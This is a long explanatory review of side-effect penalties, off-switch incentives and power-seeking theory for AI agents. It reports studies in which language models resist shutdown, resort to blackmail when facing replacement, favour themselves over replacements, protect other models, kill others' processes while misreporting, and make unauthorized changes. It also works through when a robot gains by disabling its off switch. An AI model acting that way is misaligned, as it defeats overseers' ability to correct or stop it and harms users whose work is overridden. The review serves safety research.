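The filter doesn't appear to have weakened the protection against side effects, since the figures in the other columns are the same with and without it in all four rooms. In the last two rooms, the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them.

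But these rooms could hardly have shown a drawback, because nothing in them moves unless the agent moves it. The default therefore keeps every option open, and the filter has almost nothing to remove. Testing the burning-house problem would require a room with both an event that destroys things by default and something for the agent to break, and none of the five rooms has both.

In Sushi, the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the reversibility reward's perfect result there is not evidence that the reward is safe around people.

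In the earlier experiment, the agent also could not return to the starting state, but relative reachability measured from that state still led to interference because it covers every state that was reachable at the start, not only the starting state. Many of those states include the dish, and the agent can keep them reachable by taking the dish off the belt.

### How much can such small worlds show?

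The people in these experiments follow a simple rule. The person at the belt eats the dish if it arrives and otherwise does nothing. Nobody takes the dish back, complains, or learns to keep food away from the robot. The experiments therefore can't show whether an agent would keep interfering if people resisted, or whether it would find less obvious ways to interfere.

The agent can also choose to do nothing, and it is clear what would happen if it did. A driverless car has no such obvious default. The rooms also leave out chance, so they don't test the case where a person has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase. In theory, the filter fails in that case.

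The researchers also designed the Sushi room to bring out a behavior they already expected. This is a reasonable way to check an argument, but it doesn't show how common the behavior would be in rooms not designed to produce it.

The NeurIPS reviewers of the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues had similar doubts. One objected that the method works only with all-or-nothing goals in deterministic environments, and asked how to choose a baseline when doing nothing is a bad idea. Another asked whether gridworlds were normal in this kind of research, requested benchmarks, and complained that Krakovna and colleagues had dismissed reversibility based on one simple negative result. A third found it hard to tell whether the method would work in more complex environments, but did not consider this a major weakness because the main contribution was the conceptual analysis. According to the meta-review,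 the reply to the reviews satisfied the reviewers who had raised concerns, and all the reviewers agreed that the paper should be accepted.

In both papers, Krakovna and colleagues defended their simple environments by arguing that good and bad behavior are easy to see in them and would be harder to separate in a more complex one. This seems right for their question, since one clear case is enough to show that an agent can learn to interfere because of its auxiliary reward, and the Sushi and pallet experiments provide one. The experiments are much weaker evidence that the filter would work elsewhere, because that claim has to hold in every environment where somebody uses it.

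### Larger worlds and language models

The first move to larger worlds was SafeLife, which builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. *SafeLife 1.0* introduced it because existing tests were too simple and static, and reported that agents trained without a safety penalty did their tasks well but caused large side effects. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They noted that the older gridworlds have dozens of states, while SafeLife has billions, its events can be random, and small disturbances can spread.

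One of their four tasks included objects that create new living cells at random. There, AUP agents earned 111% of the reward of comparable agents without a penalty and caused 39% of the side effects. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there without the agent. The score therefore rises both when the agent destroys a pattern that would have lived and when it saves one that would have died. A low score means the agent did little of either, but a high score could come from carelessness or interference.

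Turner and colleagues penalized some agents for every difference from the starting state, which would be expected to cause interference. These agents had few side effects in the tasks without random objects, but when random objects were present they usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. They may have been trying to keep the world from changing, or they may just have failed to learn the task, and the published scores don't show which.

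Later experiments have studied related problems. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) places a user, a bystander and an assistant in a gridworld, trains the assistant to help the user, and measures how much control the bystander still has over what happens. The bystander's loss of control is a by-product of helping the user, so it is closer to a side effect than to interference.

Language-model agents can interfere with other people's work on a computer. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that needed something already in use, such as a graphics processor, a file lock or a meeting room. They tested 17 models on 268 of these conflicts. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the existing one failed. One model, asked to start a training job, shut down a live process using the graphics processor and reported only that training was running.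 Another cancelled a recurring team meeting to get the room.

These agents explicitly recognized the conflict between the new task and the existing one in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those they acted against the existing task anyway. Even with an added instruction to avoid affecting existing work, they completed the new task and broke the old one in 38.2% of runs.

Xie and colleagues call acting against the existing task "deliberate interference", but the term has a different meaning here. Their agents took the processor or the room because they needed it for their current task, so most of what the researchers found would count as side effects under the 2020 definition, even if it was deliberate.

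*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because it counts actions that the task did not require. It gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and 15.2% of runs included a change the user had not authorized. In one type of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email while a related internal ticket is open. An agent oversteps if it also comments on the ticket, and agents overstepped in 11.0% of these runs. But the benchmark checks only whether the user authorized a change, not why the agent made it. Commenting on a ticket looks more like excessive helpfulness than an attempt to keep an option open.

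No later experiment, up to October 2026, seems to measure interference as the 2020 paper defines it, although one could easily exist under another name (researchers have called related problems clinginess, collateral damage, preemption and disempowerment). Researchers could test for interference by adapting the conflicts in *ClashBench* so that the agent's current task doesn't need the contested resource. For example, an agent asked to correct a spelling mistake might notice that another user is about to delete a large dataset. If the agent blocked the deletion, and did so more often when it had reason to expect later work with the data, this would be much better evidence of interference. It would still only be evidence about behavior, because these agents have no separate auxiliary reward from which to calculate W.

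## Would such an agent let people switch it off?

The people in these experiments ate a dish or waited for a pallet. A person can also switch the robot off, which removes nearly all of its options at once. A robot that is off can't put flowers in the vase, use the sandwich or do anything else somebody might ask of it later.

None of the five rooms in the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues had an off switch, so the figures below come from applying its formulas to the living room. Suppose the robot has no task, γ is 0.99 and all four future tasks are ten steps away. After 20 steps a person reaches the switch and turns the robot off for good, unless the robot has disabled the switch at the start. The auxiliary reward over the whole episode is then:

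| Auxiliary reward | Robot allows shutdown | Robot disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Future task reward | 0.16β | 0.90β |
| Future task reward with the baseline filter | 0.16β | 0.16β |
| Penalty for any change from the default | 0 | −0.74β |

(The last row uses the initial comparison and weights each step as the future task reward does.)

The plain future task reward favors disabling the switch. The robot gains 0.74β by doing so, four times what it gains by taking the sandwich when the person would otherwise finish it after the same 20 steps. The gain is larger because being switched off would end all four future tasks, while losing the sandwich would end only one. This assumes that nobody turns the robot on again. If people always restarted it within five steps, its attainability while off would be about 0.86, and most of the incentive would disappear.

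With the baseline filter, the reference robot stands still and the person switches it off at step 20. From then on the reference robot can't do any future task, so the real robot gets no credit for being able to do them. By the 2020 definition, disabling the switch brings no gain and there is no interference incentive. There may even be a tiny loss. A uniform F includes the state in which the robot is off, and a robot without a working switch can't reach it, but among 1,000 possible goals this costs at most about 0.001β. (The robot could still gain by ending its episode just before step 20, through the gap in the proof described earlier.)

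### A tie that the task breaks

Now suppose the robot also has a job that takes 30 steps and gives a reward of 1 at the end. If the person switches it off at step 20, it gets nothing. If it spends two extra steps disabling the switch, it finishes at step 32, and the reward is worth about 0.72 at the start. The filtered reward is nearly the same either way, so the robot disables the switch at any ordinary β.

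A tie between interfering and not interfering did little harm in the sandwich example, because carrying a box gives the robot no reason to take anybody's lunch. But almost any unfinished job gives it a reason to stay on. Removing an incentive to interfere therefore doesn't give the agent a reason not to interfere. The 2020 definition doesn't class disabling the switch as interference, because the robot does it for the sake of its current task.

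After step 20 the filter also stops protecting everything else, so the robot can break the vase without penalty. This is the burning-house problem again, except that the robot caused it by staying on.

A penalty for any change in the robot's options, up or down, also applies to staying on when the person would otherwise have switched it off. Disabling the switch then gains 0.72 in task reward but incurs a penalty of 0.74β, so the robot lets the person switch it off if β is above about 1 (ignoring any penalty for the job itself). The penalty also gives the robot no reason to switch itself off when nobody was going to press the switch, because that would change its options just as much.

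Both properties are on a list of requirements for agents with a shutdown button by Nate Soares and colleagues (2015). *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) shows how hard it is to meet them by adjusting only the task reward. In a simulated car factory, an agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car it makes until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 for each one after that. It can divert a tenth of its output to lobbying for an earlier or later press. The agent lobbies for a later press if the reward for each electric car after the press is 1, and for an earlier press if it is 2.5. Of the values Holtman tried, only 2 stopped the lobbying, since the agent then earns the same before and after the press.

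The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result in 2024. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the theorem covers agents that satisfy some standard conditions of rational choice and care about outcomes but not about whether they tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will cause the press if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed. The filtered robot fits this description, since its job gives it a preference for staying on. An agent penalized for any change seems to fall outside the theorem, because the penalty also applies to tampering with the button.

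### Why one step is too short a comparison

Turner and colleagues gave shutdown as their reason for making AUP penalize gains as well as losses. People must be able to correct the agent, and a robot that avoids correction by hiding somewhere in the factory has more options than one that is off. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from hiding. The penalty for gains also applies when an agent becomes better able to do what people want, even though nobody minds that kind of gain.

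Penalizing gains isn't enough if AUP looks only one step ahead. In their example, the single auxiliary reward is 1 for every step in which the agent is on. People will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps. Turner and colleagues compare disabling the switch at the first opportunity with waiting one step:

disable now: 1/(1−γ) = 250

wait one step: γ/(1−γ) = 249

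with γ at 0.996, the value in their experiments. The difference is only 1 because, as with the sandwich, an agent that waits can still act one step later. (By the definition of the reward, the difference should arguably be 0, since the agent is still on while it waits. That would make the problem worse.)

At a λ of 0.67, the penalty for disabling the switch is therefore about 0.67 × 1/249, or 0.003. If AUP instead compared staying on with being off, the difference would be about 250 and the penalty about 0.67. Reaching the goal adds another penalty of about 0.67, because it ends the episode and all auxiliary rewards. The two penalties would total about 1.34, more than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so the agent would do better not to disable the switch.

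Rollouts make this comparison possible if they extend past the moment of shutdown, because the agent is then on at the end of one predicted future and off at the end of the other.

### The off-switch experiments

Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld called Correction. The agent is shut down before it can reach its goal unless it removes the off switch within the first two steps. The hidden score works as it did in the pallet test, so the agent scores best by leaving the switch alone, even though it then never reaches the goal.

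In their relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues used the same world under the name Survival Incentive. The table shows which agents left the switch alone in each study:

| What the penalty counts | Comparison | AUP study | Relative reachability study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | Stepwise, with rollouts | Yes | – |
| Any change | Stepwise, no rollouts | No | – |
| Losses only | Stepwise, with rollouts | No | – |
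| Any change | Initial | Yes | Yes |
| Losses only | Initial | No | No |
| Any change | Starting state | No | Yes |
| Losses only | Starting state | – | Yes |

An agent with no penalty also disabled the switch in the AUP study. The "losses only" agent with the initial comparison was relative reachability, which failed where full AUP passed. In the other study, penalties for losses alone failed in the same way whether they measured reachability or attainable utility. Krakovna and colleagues had again kept the best β for each penalty, so a heavier penalty apparently would not have helped. This fits the calculation for the living room. The agent is off in the reference world, so an agent that is still on has lost nothing by comparison.

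The unreachability measure did pass with the initial comparison, even though it ignores gains. The baseline state here is being off, and an agent that has removed its switch presumably can't return to that state.

The two papers report different results for the starting-state comparison. Turner and colleagues found that an AUP agent using it disabled the switch, while Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left the switch alone under every penalty that used it, "probably because this is an irreversible action". The difference may come from the weight of the penalty. Turner and colleagues kept λ at 0.67 for this test and noted that the agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues could choose a β as high as 300. If so, their agents with this comparison may have behaved well only because the penalty outweighed the goal. Relying on the comparison would be unwise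 anyway, because it also made agents take the sushi.

In the relative reachability paper, the table summarizing these results is wrongly captioned "Vase environment summary". The text makes clear that the table belongs to the off-switch world.

The results also depend on how the simulation represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues report that the two kinds of penalty did not show the same contrast in another test world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. They had no results of their own for the stepwise comparison in the off-switch world because their method for computing rollouts required a deterministic environment. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass if it used the stepwise comparison and counted gains, but they did not test that version.

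### The price of penalizing gains

A penalty for any change discourages useful changes too. Suppose a robot mends the door that used to jam half of the time. The attainability of a goal behind the door rises from 0.45 to 0.90, and AUP penalizes this repair as heavily as damage that lowers attainability from 0.90 to 0.45. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that such a penalty can hinder desirable change more than a penalty for losses does. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose control system discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its other work. They would want the system to use this method, but a measure that treats all impact as bad would discourage doing so.

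Rollouts also have a drawback. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent that predicts it will do nothing after its next action can plan to jump but not to land. The longer the rollout, the more dangerous ordinary actions look, because the rollout assumes the agent will leave them half finished. But a short rollout may end before the shutdown has any effect.

Designers could penalize tampering with the switch directly, since they are unlikely to overlook it. This penalty wouldn't apply when a door is mended. But it wouldn't stop the robot from hiding in the factory, and listing every way to avoid shutdown would be as hard as listing everything the robot might break.

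The continuing reward that Krakovna and colleagues proposed to prevent offsetting would give the robot in the example with the 30-step job more to lose from shutdown. The robot would then let people switch it off only if β were even higher.

### Do language models resist shutdown?

Language models have no auxiliary reward for future options, but researchers have tested whether they obstruct shutdown. Thorstad discusses a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models math problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. With an instruction to allow shutdown in the prompt, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

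Thorstad doesn't find the initial resistance surprising, because the models had an assignment and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. They resemble the robot with the baseline filter, which gains nothing from staying on except the chance to finish its job. Ambiguous instructions may explain much of the rest. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind explicitly told three models that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It did not return when the team told the models that a newer model would replace them.

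In another test, the same team gave the shutdown order only after the models had finished the problems, and all three complied in every run. This is the most useful result on option-keeping, because a model trying to stay available for later tasks would have about as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it, while a model trying to finish the problems would have no reason to resist once they were done. The result doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying on that the instructions overrode, and it comes from one artificial setting.

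Task completion explains another experiment less well. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in fictional companies that planned to replace them, and some models resorted to blackmail. Most still did so when given no explicit goal. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, notes that the models sometimes reasoned about their value to the company rather than their own survival. The scenario also made a harmful act the only way to preserve the model's goal, so the model may have been solving the problem as presented. The review calls the evidence for self-preservation weakly positive and concludes that it can't yet separate an instrumental motive from the effects of the scenario.

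In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by asking models to make the same decision in two roles. Each of 1,000 scenarios compared a system in use with a replacement that scored better on average, by up to five percentage points. A model answered first as the current system and then as the replacement. They measured how often it recommended keeping the current system in the first role but installing the replacement in the second.

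Of 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast that does not reason before answering. Reasoning reduced the bias in the models where Migliarini and colleagues varied it. In Qwen3-30B, for example, the rate was 76.6% for the ordinary version and 33.2% for the reasoning version. The bias was strongest when the replacement was better by less than two points, where keeping the old system is easiest to defend.

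An agent that kept its options open would choose itself in both roles, so these results are compatible with that motive, but they are equally compatible with a model arguing for whichever side the prompt assigned to it. The bias fell when the prompt described the replacement as a continuation of the current model, but such a prompt also makes the two sides less distinct, so the drop doesn't show which explanation is right. The models also only made recommendations, and none of them had to obstruct a shutdown.

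The motive of keeping options open does not explain some behavior well. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes findings that models have protected other models from shutdown, often without an explicit incentive. A model that protects another gains no options of its own unless it expects to need the other model later.

The self-preservation studies in the 2026 review also present models with an immediate threat. They don't test whether a model gathers resources or takes preventive action long before anyone proposes to switch it off. An agent that valued its future options would have reason to act early, particularly if waiting made shutdown harder to avoid.

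## Can an ordinary goal create the same incentive?

A robot with an unfinished job can have a reason to keep a door open or take a sandwich, just as it can have a reason to disable its off switch. The 2020 definition doesn't count this as an interference incentive, but a robot that blocks a door for this reason affects the person on the other side in much the same way.

How many goals give an agent a reason to protect its options? Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed the first formal theory of this question. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a reward function R, let V*_R(s) be the most discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s. The power of a state is an average of this value over a probability distribution of reward functions, with two corrections:

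POWER(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward, which the agent cannot change. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

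The future task reward of Krakovna and colleagues is almost the same quantity as power, since it also averages the best achievable value over a set of tasks. But their agent receives this average as a reward, so it obviously has a reason to raise it. In the work on power, the agent pursues only its own goal, and researchers calculate the average from outside. They therefore need a proof to show that such an agent would still tend to keep its options open.

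### Counting goals at a workshop door

Imagine a robot in a hallway. One way leads to the kitchen, and the other leads to a workshop with a bench and a storeroom. A person is about to lock the workshop for good, and the robot can prevent this by standing in the doorway. It must eventually settle in the kitchen, at the bench or in the storeroom. Its goal gives one of these places a value of 10, another 5 and the last 0, so there are six possible goals:

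| Kitchen | Bench | Storeroom | Gain from keeping the workshop open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

For four of the six goals, the robot does better by stopping the person. For the other two it gains nothing, so even a tiny penalty for stopping the person makes it leave them alone. If the penalty is 6, the robot does better by stopping the person only for the last two goals, and if it is more than 10, for none. More generally, if the person's act closes off m places and leaves k open, and the penalty for stopping it is almost zero, the robot does better by stopping it for a fraction m/(m+k) of the goals.

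If all three places are equally likely future tasks, an agent with the future task reward has an incentive to keep the workshop open whatever its current job is. An agent with an ordinary goal protects only the options it needs for its goal, but the baseline filter would not restrain it, because the filter changes only the auxiliary reward.

The values in the table come from a Pac-Man example in Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), where Pac-Man can die at once or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. Their argument relies on swapping values. For any goal where the kitchen is best, swapping the values of the kitchen and the bench gives a goal where the bench is best, and swapping the values of the kitchen and the storeroom gives one where the storeroom is best. Each goal that favors the kitchen therefore has two counterparts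 that favor the workshop, and no two kitchen goals share a counterpart.

Turner and colleagues had already proved a general result of this kind. Suppose the futures open to an agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, if the states are relabeled. Under some further conditions, the action with more futures is optimal for most reward functions, at every discount factor. To define "most", they take any reward function, shuffle which states get which rewards, and count how many of the shuffled versions favor each action.

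A related theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited time. These agents tend to end up where there are more places to settle, so most goals favor avoiding shutdown. But a one-off loss of reward doesn't change an average over unlimited time, so such an agent would accept almost any one-off loss to stop the person at the workshop. The theorem is therefore much less informative about a robot whose job ends in an hour.

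The action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice, either. In an example from the paper's appendix, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

Turner and colleagues also suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, since doing so removes options. Yet the robot with the box broke the vase to save two steps. The two results are compatible because a random reward function gives each arrangement of the room its own value, while the box reward does not depend on the vase. The rewards people write often depend on only a small part of the room, and in this case that led the robot to break the vase.

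### What the theorems assume

The 2019 theorems apply to an agent that follows an optimal policy in a world with a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and knows how its actions change the world. The person with the key is part of that world, like the frost in the earlier plant example. The model can include a person who always reacts the same way, but not one who works out what the robot wants and plans around it.

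The count can change depending on how the person reacts. If the person would respond to a blocked doorway by cutting the robot's power, leaving it in the hallway with a reward of 0, no goal in the table would favor blocking the door. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others in their environment, but acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents.

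Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if, for every setting that makes it choose A over B, some shuffled version of that setting makes it choose B over A. If each setting that leads to A has n shuffled versions that lead to B, and no two of those settings share a version, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. The result covers good planners, some learning algorithms and even an agent that picks outcomes at random, but not an agent that always does the same thing.

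The result depends on whether one shuffles rewards among actions or among outcomes. In one of their examples, from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a character has five actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. When rewards attach to actions, at least four times as many settings favor some other action as favor climbing down. When rewards attach to outcomes, most settings favor climbing down, because surviving lets the character reach more outcomes.

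An agent also has to be able to reach the extra outcomes. An older learning algorithm, DQN, never got out of the game's first room, so no choice of reward could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better algorithms would be more retargetable and would therefore tend more strongly to seek power. In 2022 they thought training an agent on a task was not yet dangerous, because the algorithms of the time could not learn the complicated behavior needed to resist being switched off.

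In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider the goals that training hasn't ruled out, meaning all the reward functions under which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. For example, in a game where the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent may have learned to want the coin or to want the end of the level, and training doesn't distinguish the two. Training also doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so one can shuffle those rewards freely.

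The agent then faces an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Suppose carrying on lets it reach n states that it can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, at least n/(n+1) of the remaining goals favor carrying on. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

This result assumes that the agent has learned a goal and that every goal that fits its training is equally likely. It also assumes that rewards can't be negative and that the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. The limit on rewards matters because if every further step had a negative reward, most goals could favor stopping. The assumption about unfamiliar states makes the result more relevant to a robot in a new building than to one in a living room it knows well. Neither this paper nor Turner and Tadepalli's extends the theorems to several agents with separate goals.

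### Incentives to control a variable

Someone who knows an agent's reward can study its incentives without averaging over goals. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node represents the agent's decision and at least one represents its utility, the quantity it tries to maximize.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can change its utility by influencing X. Formally, for every optimal policy,

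E[U_{X_d} | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes]

Here U_{X_d} is the utility the agent would get if it kept its actual decision but X took the value it would have had under another decision d. A diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a path of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. Such a path does not imply that the incentive is strong.

Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and gets a reward for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on, so the system may have a reason to change those opinions. Posts that stir up strong emotions, for instance, may make the user's clicks easier to predict. One remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, so that changing the user's opinions brings no benefit. Like the baseline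 filter, this replaces the actual outcome with one that the agent's influence hasn't altered.

According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier definition overstated agents' incentives by including events they could not bring about. The newer definition requires the agent to have some influence over the event, so a robot too slow to reach the table has no incentive to take the sandwich.

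An instrumental control incentive and an interference incentive often occur together. If a robot gets a reward for future tasks that need the sandwich, it has an instrumental control incentive on the sandwich. If it also gains by taking the sandwich, it has an interference incentive too.

A robot can have an instrumental control incentive without an interference incentive. Suppose its job is to deliver the sandwich to a neighbor, and the person at the table will eat it unless the robot takes it first. The robot has an instrumental control incentive because the sandwich lies on the path from its decision to its reward. It has no interference incentive because it has no auxiliary reward, but the person still loses lunch when the robot does its job.

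An agent can also have an interference incentive without an instrumental control incentive on the thing it interferes with. Suppose designers want a robot to keep watch, so they add an auxiliary reward for every step it spends beside the table. By default, the robot stands in the corner. When it stands at the table, it happens to block the person's way to the sandwich. Going to the table raises W, so there is an interference incentive. But what happens to the sandwich doesn't affect the robot's reward, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive only on its own position.

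A robot has an instrumental control incentive on the box it is supposed to carry, so such an incentive is not in itself a warning sign. The definition doesn't compare the agent's behavior with a default course of action, so it can't distinguish using something for a task from interfering with someone else's use of it. Everitt and colleagues note that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives and requires knowing what causes what. It also covers only a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

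### From random goals to real agents

The main objection to drawing conclusions from the power theorems is that nobody picks an agent's goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Turner and Tadepalli add that a trained agent may not pursue its training reward, because the reward shapes the agent during training but doesn't guarantee what it will do in new situations. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue the same means. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that predictions of catastrophe need a strong version of this idea, and that neither the theorems nor the leading informal argument supports a version that strong.

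In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts random goals for the sake of argument and still finds only weak tendencies. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. For any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the count at the workshop door. A robot with random desires is as likely to prefer the kitchen with the workshop locked as the bench with the workshop open. Stopping the person has an advantage only because it leaves the robot a further choice.

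Gallow does find biases toward acts that leave more choices for later, preserve one's desires, and leave less to chance. These biases can be small. In one example of the bias against chance, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. The bias against chance might also discourage interference, since a robot that blocks a doorway may find it harder to predict what the person will do next. Gallow concludes that the three biases "at best weakly support" the claim that superintelligent machines would lead to catastrophe by default.

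The size of the bias toward later choices depends on how one describes the outcomes. Gallow allows Sia to care about any difference between them, so settling in the kitchen with the workshop open is a different outcome from settling there with it locked. The robot then has four outcomes, three of which require stopping the person, so random desires favor stopping the person 75% of the time. If the robot could settle in any of eight spots in the kitchen, there are 18 outcomes. Ten require stopping the person, so the share falls to 56%. A uniform distribution of future tasks had a similar problem, because it gave an object more weight the more places it could be.

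Gallow also argues that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help with many goals, but most people don't try to earn it because it would take a lot of time and they might fail. Some people reply that such drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes we know what the superintelligence wants.

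Other philosophers question individual steps in these arguments. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that they need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and finds fault with the existing accounts. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, although Gallow finds a bias toward preserving them. An agent that doesn't mind its goals changing may have less reason to protect options that are useful only for its present goals.

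One reply to the objection about random goals is that training might favor goals that lead to power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with harmful goals could behave well during training because it expects supervisors to penalize anything else. The high rewards it earned would then reinforce those goals. This would explain how such goals could survive training, but it assumes the agent already has them and understands its situation. Krakovna and Kramar's result does not assume this kind of deception, because it relies only on what training leaves undetermined.

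Some critics say that people seek power because of their evolutionary history, which machines don't share. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues in reply that the case for power-seeking rests on the usefulness of power, not on human instinct. But it takes seriously a stronger version of the objection, which is that evolution was never aimed at producing creatures that don't seek power, and that training AI systems not to seek it may not be very hard if developers make the effort.

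*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the more limited claim that instrumental convergence contains an important truth but is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. A household robot deciding whether to block a door has no such chance, so convergence is a poor guide to what it will do. If the robot's goal is known, it is better to check whether the robot needs the workshop to achieve it. A robot that only has to carry a box to the kitchen does not need the workshop.

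## Does it help to reward other people's options instead?

When the robot takes the sandwich, the person goes without lunch, but the future task reward depends only on what the robot itself could do later. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, proposed a reward that also depends on how well other people will do once the agent has finished. The agent receives its task reward r₁ at every step, and when it reaches a terminal state s′ it receives an extra amount:

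r = α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own task and to other people, respectively. F is calculated from a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). V(s′) is the discounted reward someone can expect from s′ onward if they behave as they usually do. The value functions may belong to different people or be different guesses about one person's value function.

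Alamdari and colleagues give three versions of F:

- the expected return, Σ P(V) · V(s′)
- the worst case, which is the lowest V(s′) of any value function with a probability above zero
- the expected return without credit for improvements, Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀))

The comparison used a gridworld where six agents, each with its own door, want to play with the same doll. The first agent to play decides where to leave it. If that agent is rewarded for the others' expected return, it leaves the doll near most of their doors. If it is rewarded for the worst case, it makes the longest walk to the doll as short as possible. If it gets no credit for improvements, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others. An agent rewarded for its own future tasks leaves the doll at its own door.

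If γ is 1, the future task reward without a baseline filter is a special case of this formula in which every value function is the agent's own. The difference matters when the next person has other needs or abilities. To test this, Alamdari and colleagues had one agent cook in a kitchen and another use it afterwards. The table gives the first cook's extra steps, then the change in the second cook's steps:

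| Reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0, fails | 0, fails | 0, fails | 0, 0 |
| Task and own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, fails | 1, +1 | 1, −2 |
| Task and next cook's return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

"Fails" means that the second cook can't do the task at all. In the peanut test, the second cook has an allergy. An agent that considers only its own future tasks wipes the kitchen down but doesn't disinfect it. In the salt test, the first cook is tall and may put the salt on a shelf that the shorter second cook takes longer to reach. In the cookie test, the agent turns on the oven for the next cook. The 2020 definition would count this as interference, although few cooks would mind.

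These results show that other people's abilities matter, but the agent's job was easy because it knew exactly what the next cook wanted. Being more considerate wasn't always better, either. In another test, where agents shared the only key to a workshop, a slightly considerate agent returned the key with almost no loss of reward, while a very considerate one carried so much material for the next agent that their average reward fell.

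### Lunch eaten or lunch kept

Alamdari and colleagues assume that other people act only after the agent has finished. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the agent would take food from someone having lunch while it works, but one can apply the formula to the living room.

Suppose lunch is worth 1 to the person, who will finish it at step 20, and the robot delivers its box at step 15. With five steps left and a γ of 0.99, the person's expected return is 0.95. If the robot has taken the sandwich, the return is 0. Taking the sandwich therefore lowers the robot's reward, whereas the robot gained from taking it under the future task reward.

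This works because the person's expected return under their own behavior includes the meal, whereas their remaining options shrink when they eat. Alamdari and colleagues also propose a reward for options, which replaces F with the probability that the next person will be able to start whatever they want to do. In their test, five agents may later need a key to collect a package, and each can enter only some of the rooms where the key can be left. When α₂ is 1, the agent leaves the key where two of the five can get it. When α₂ is 5, it walks further so that four can, and at 25 it walks further still so that all five can.

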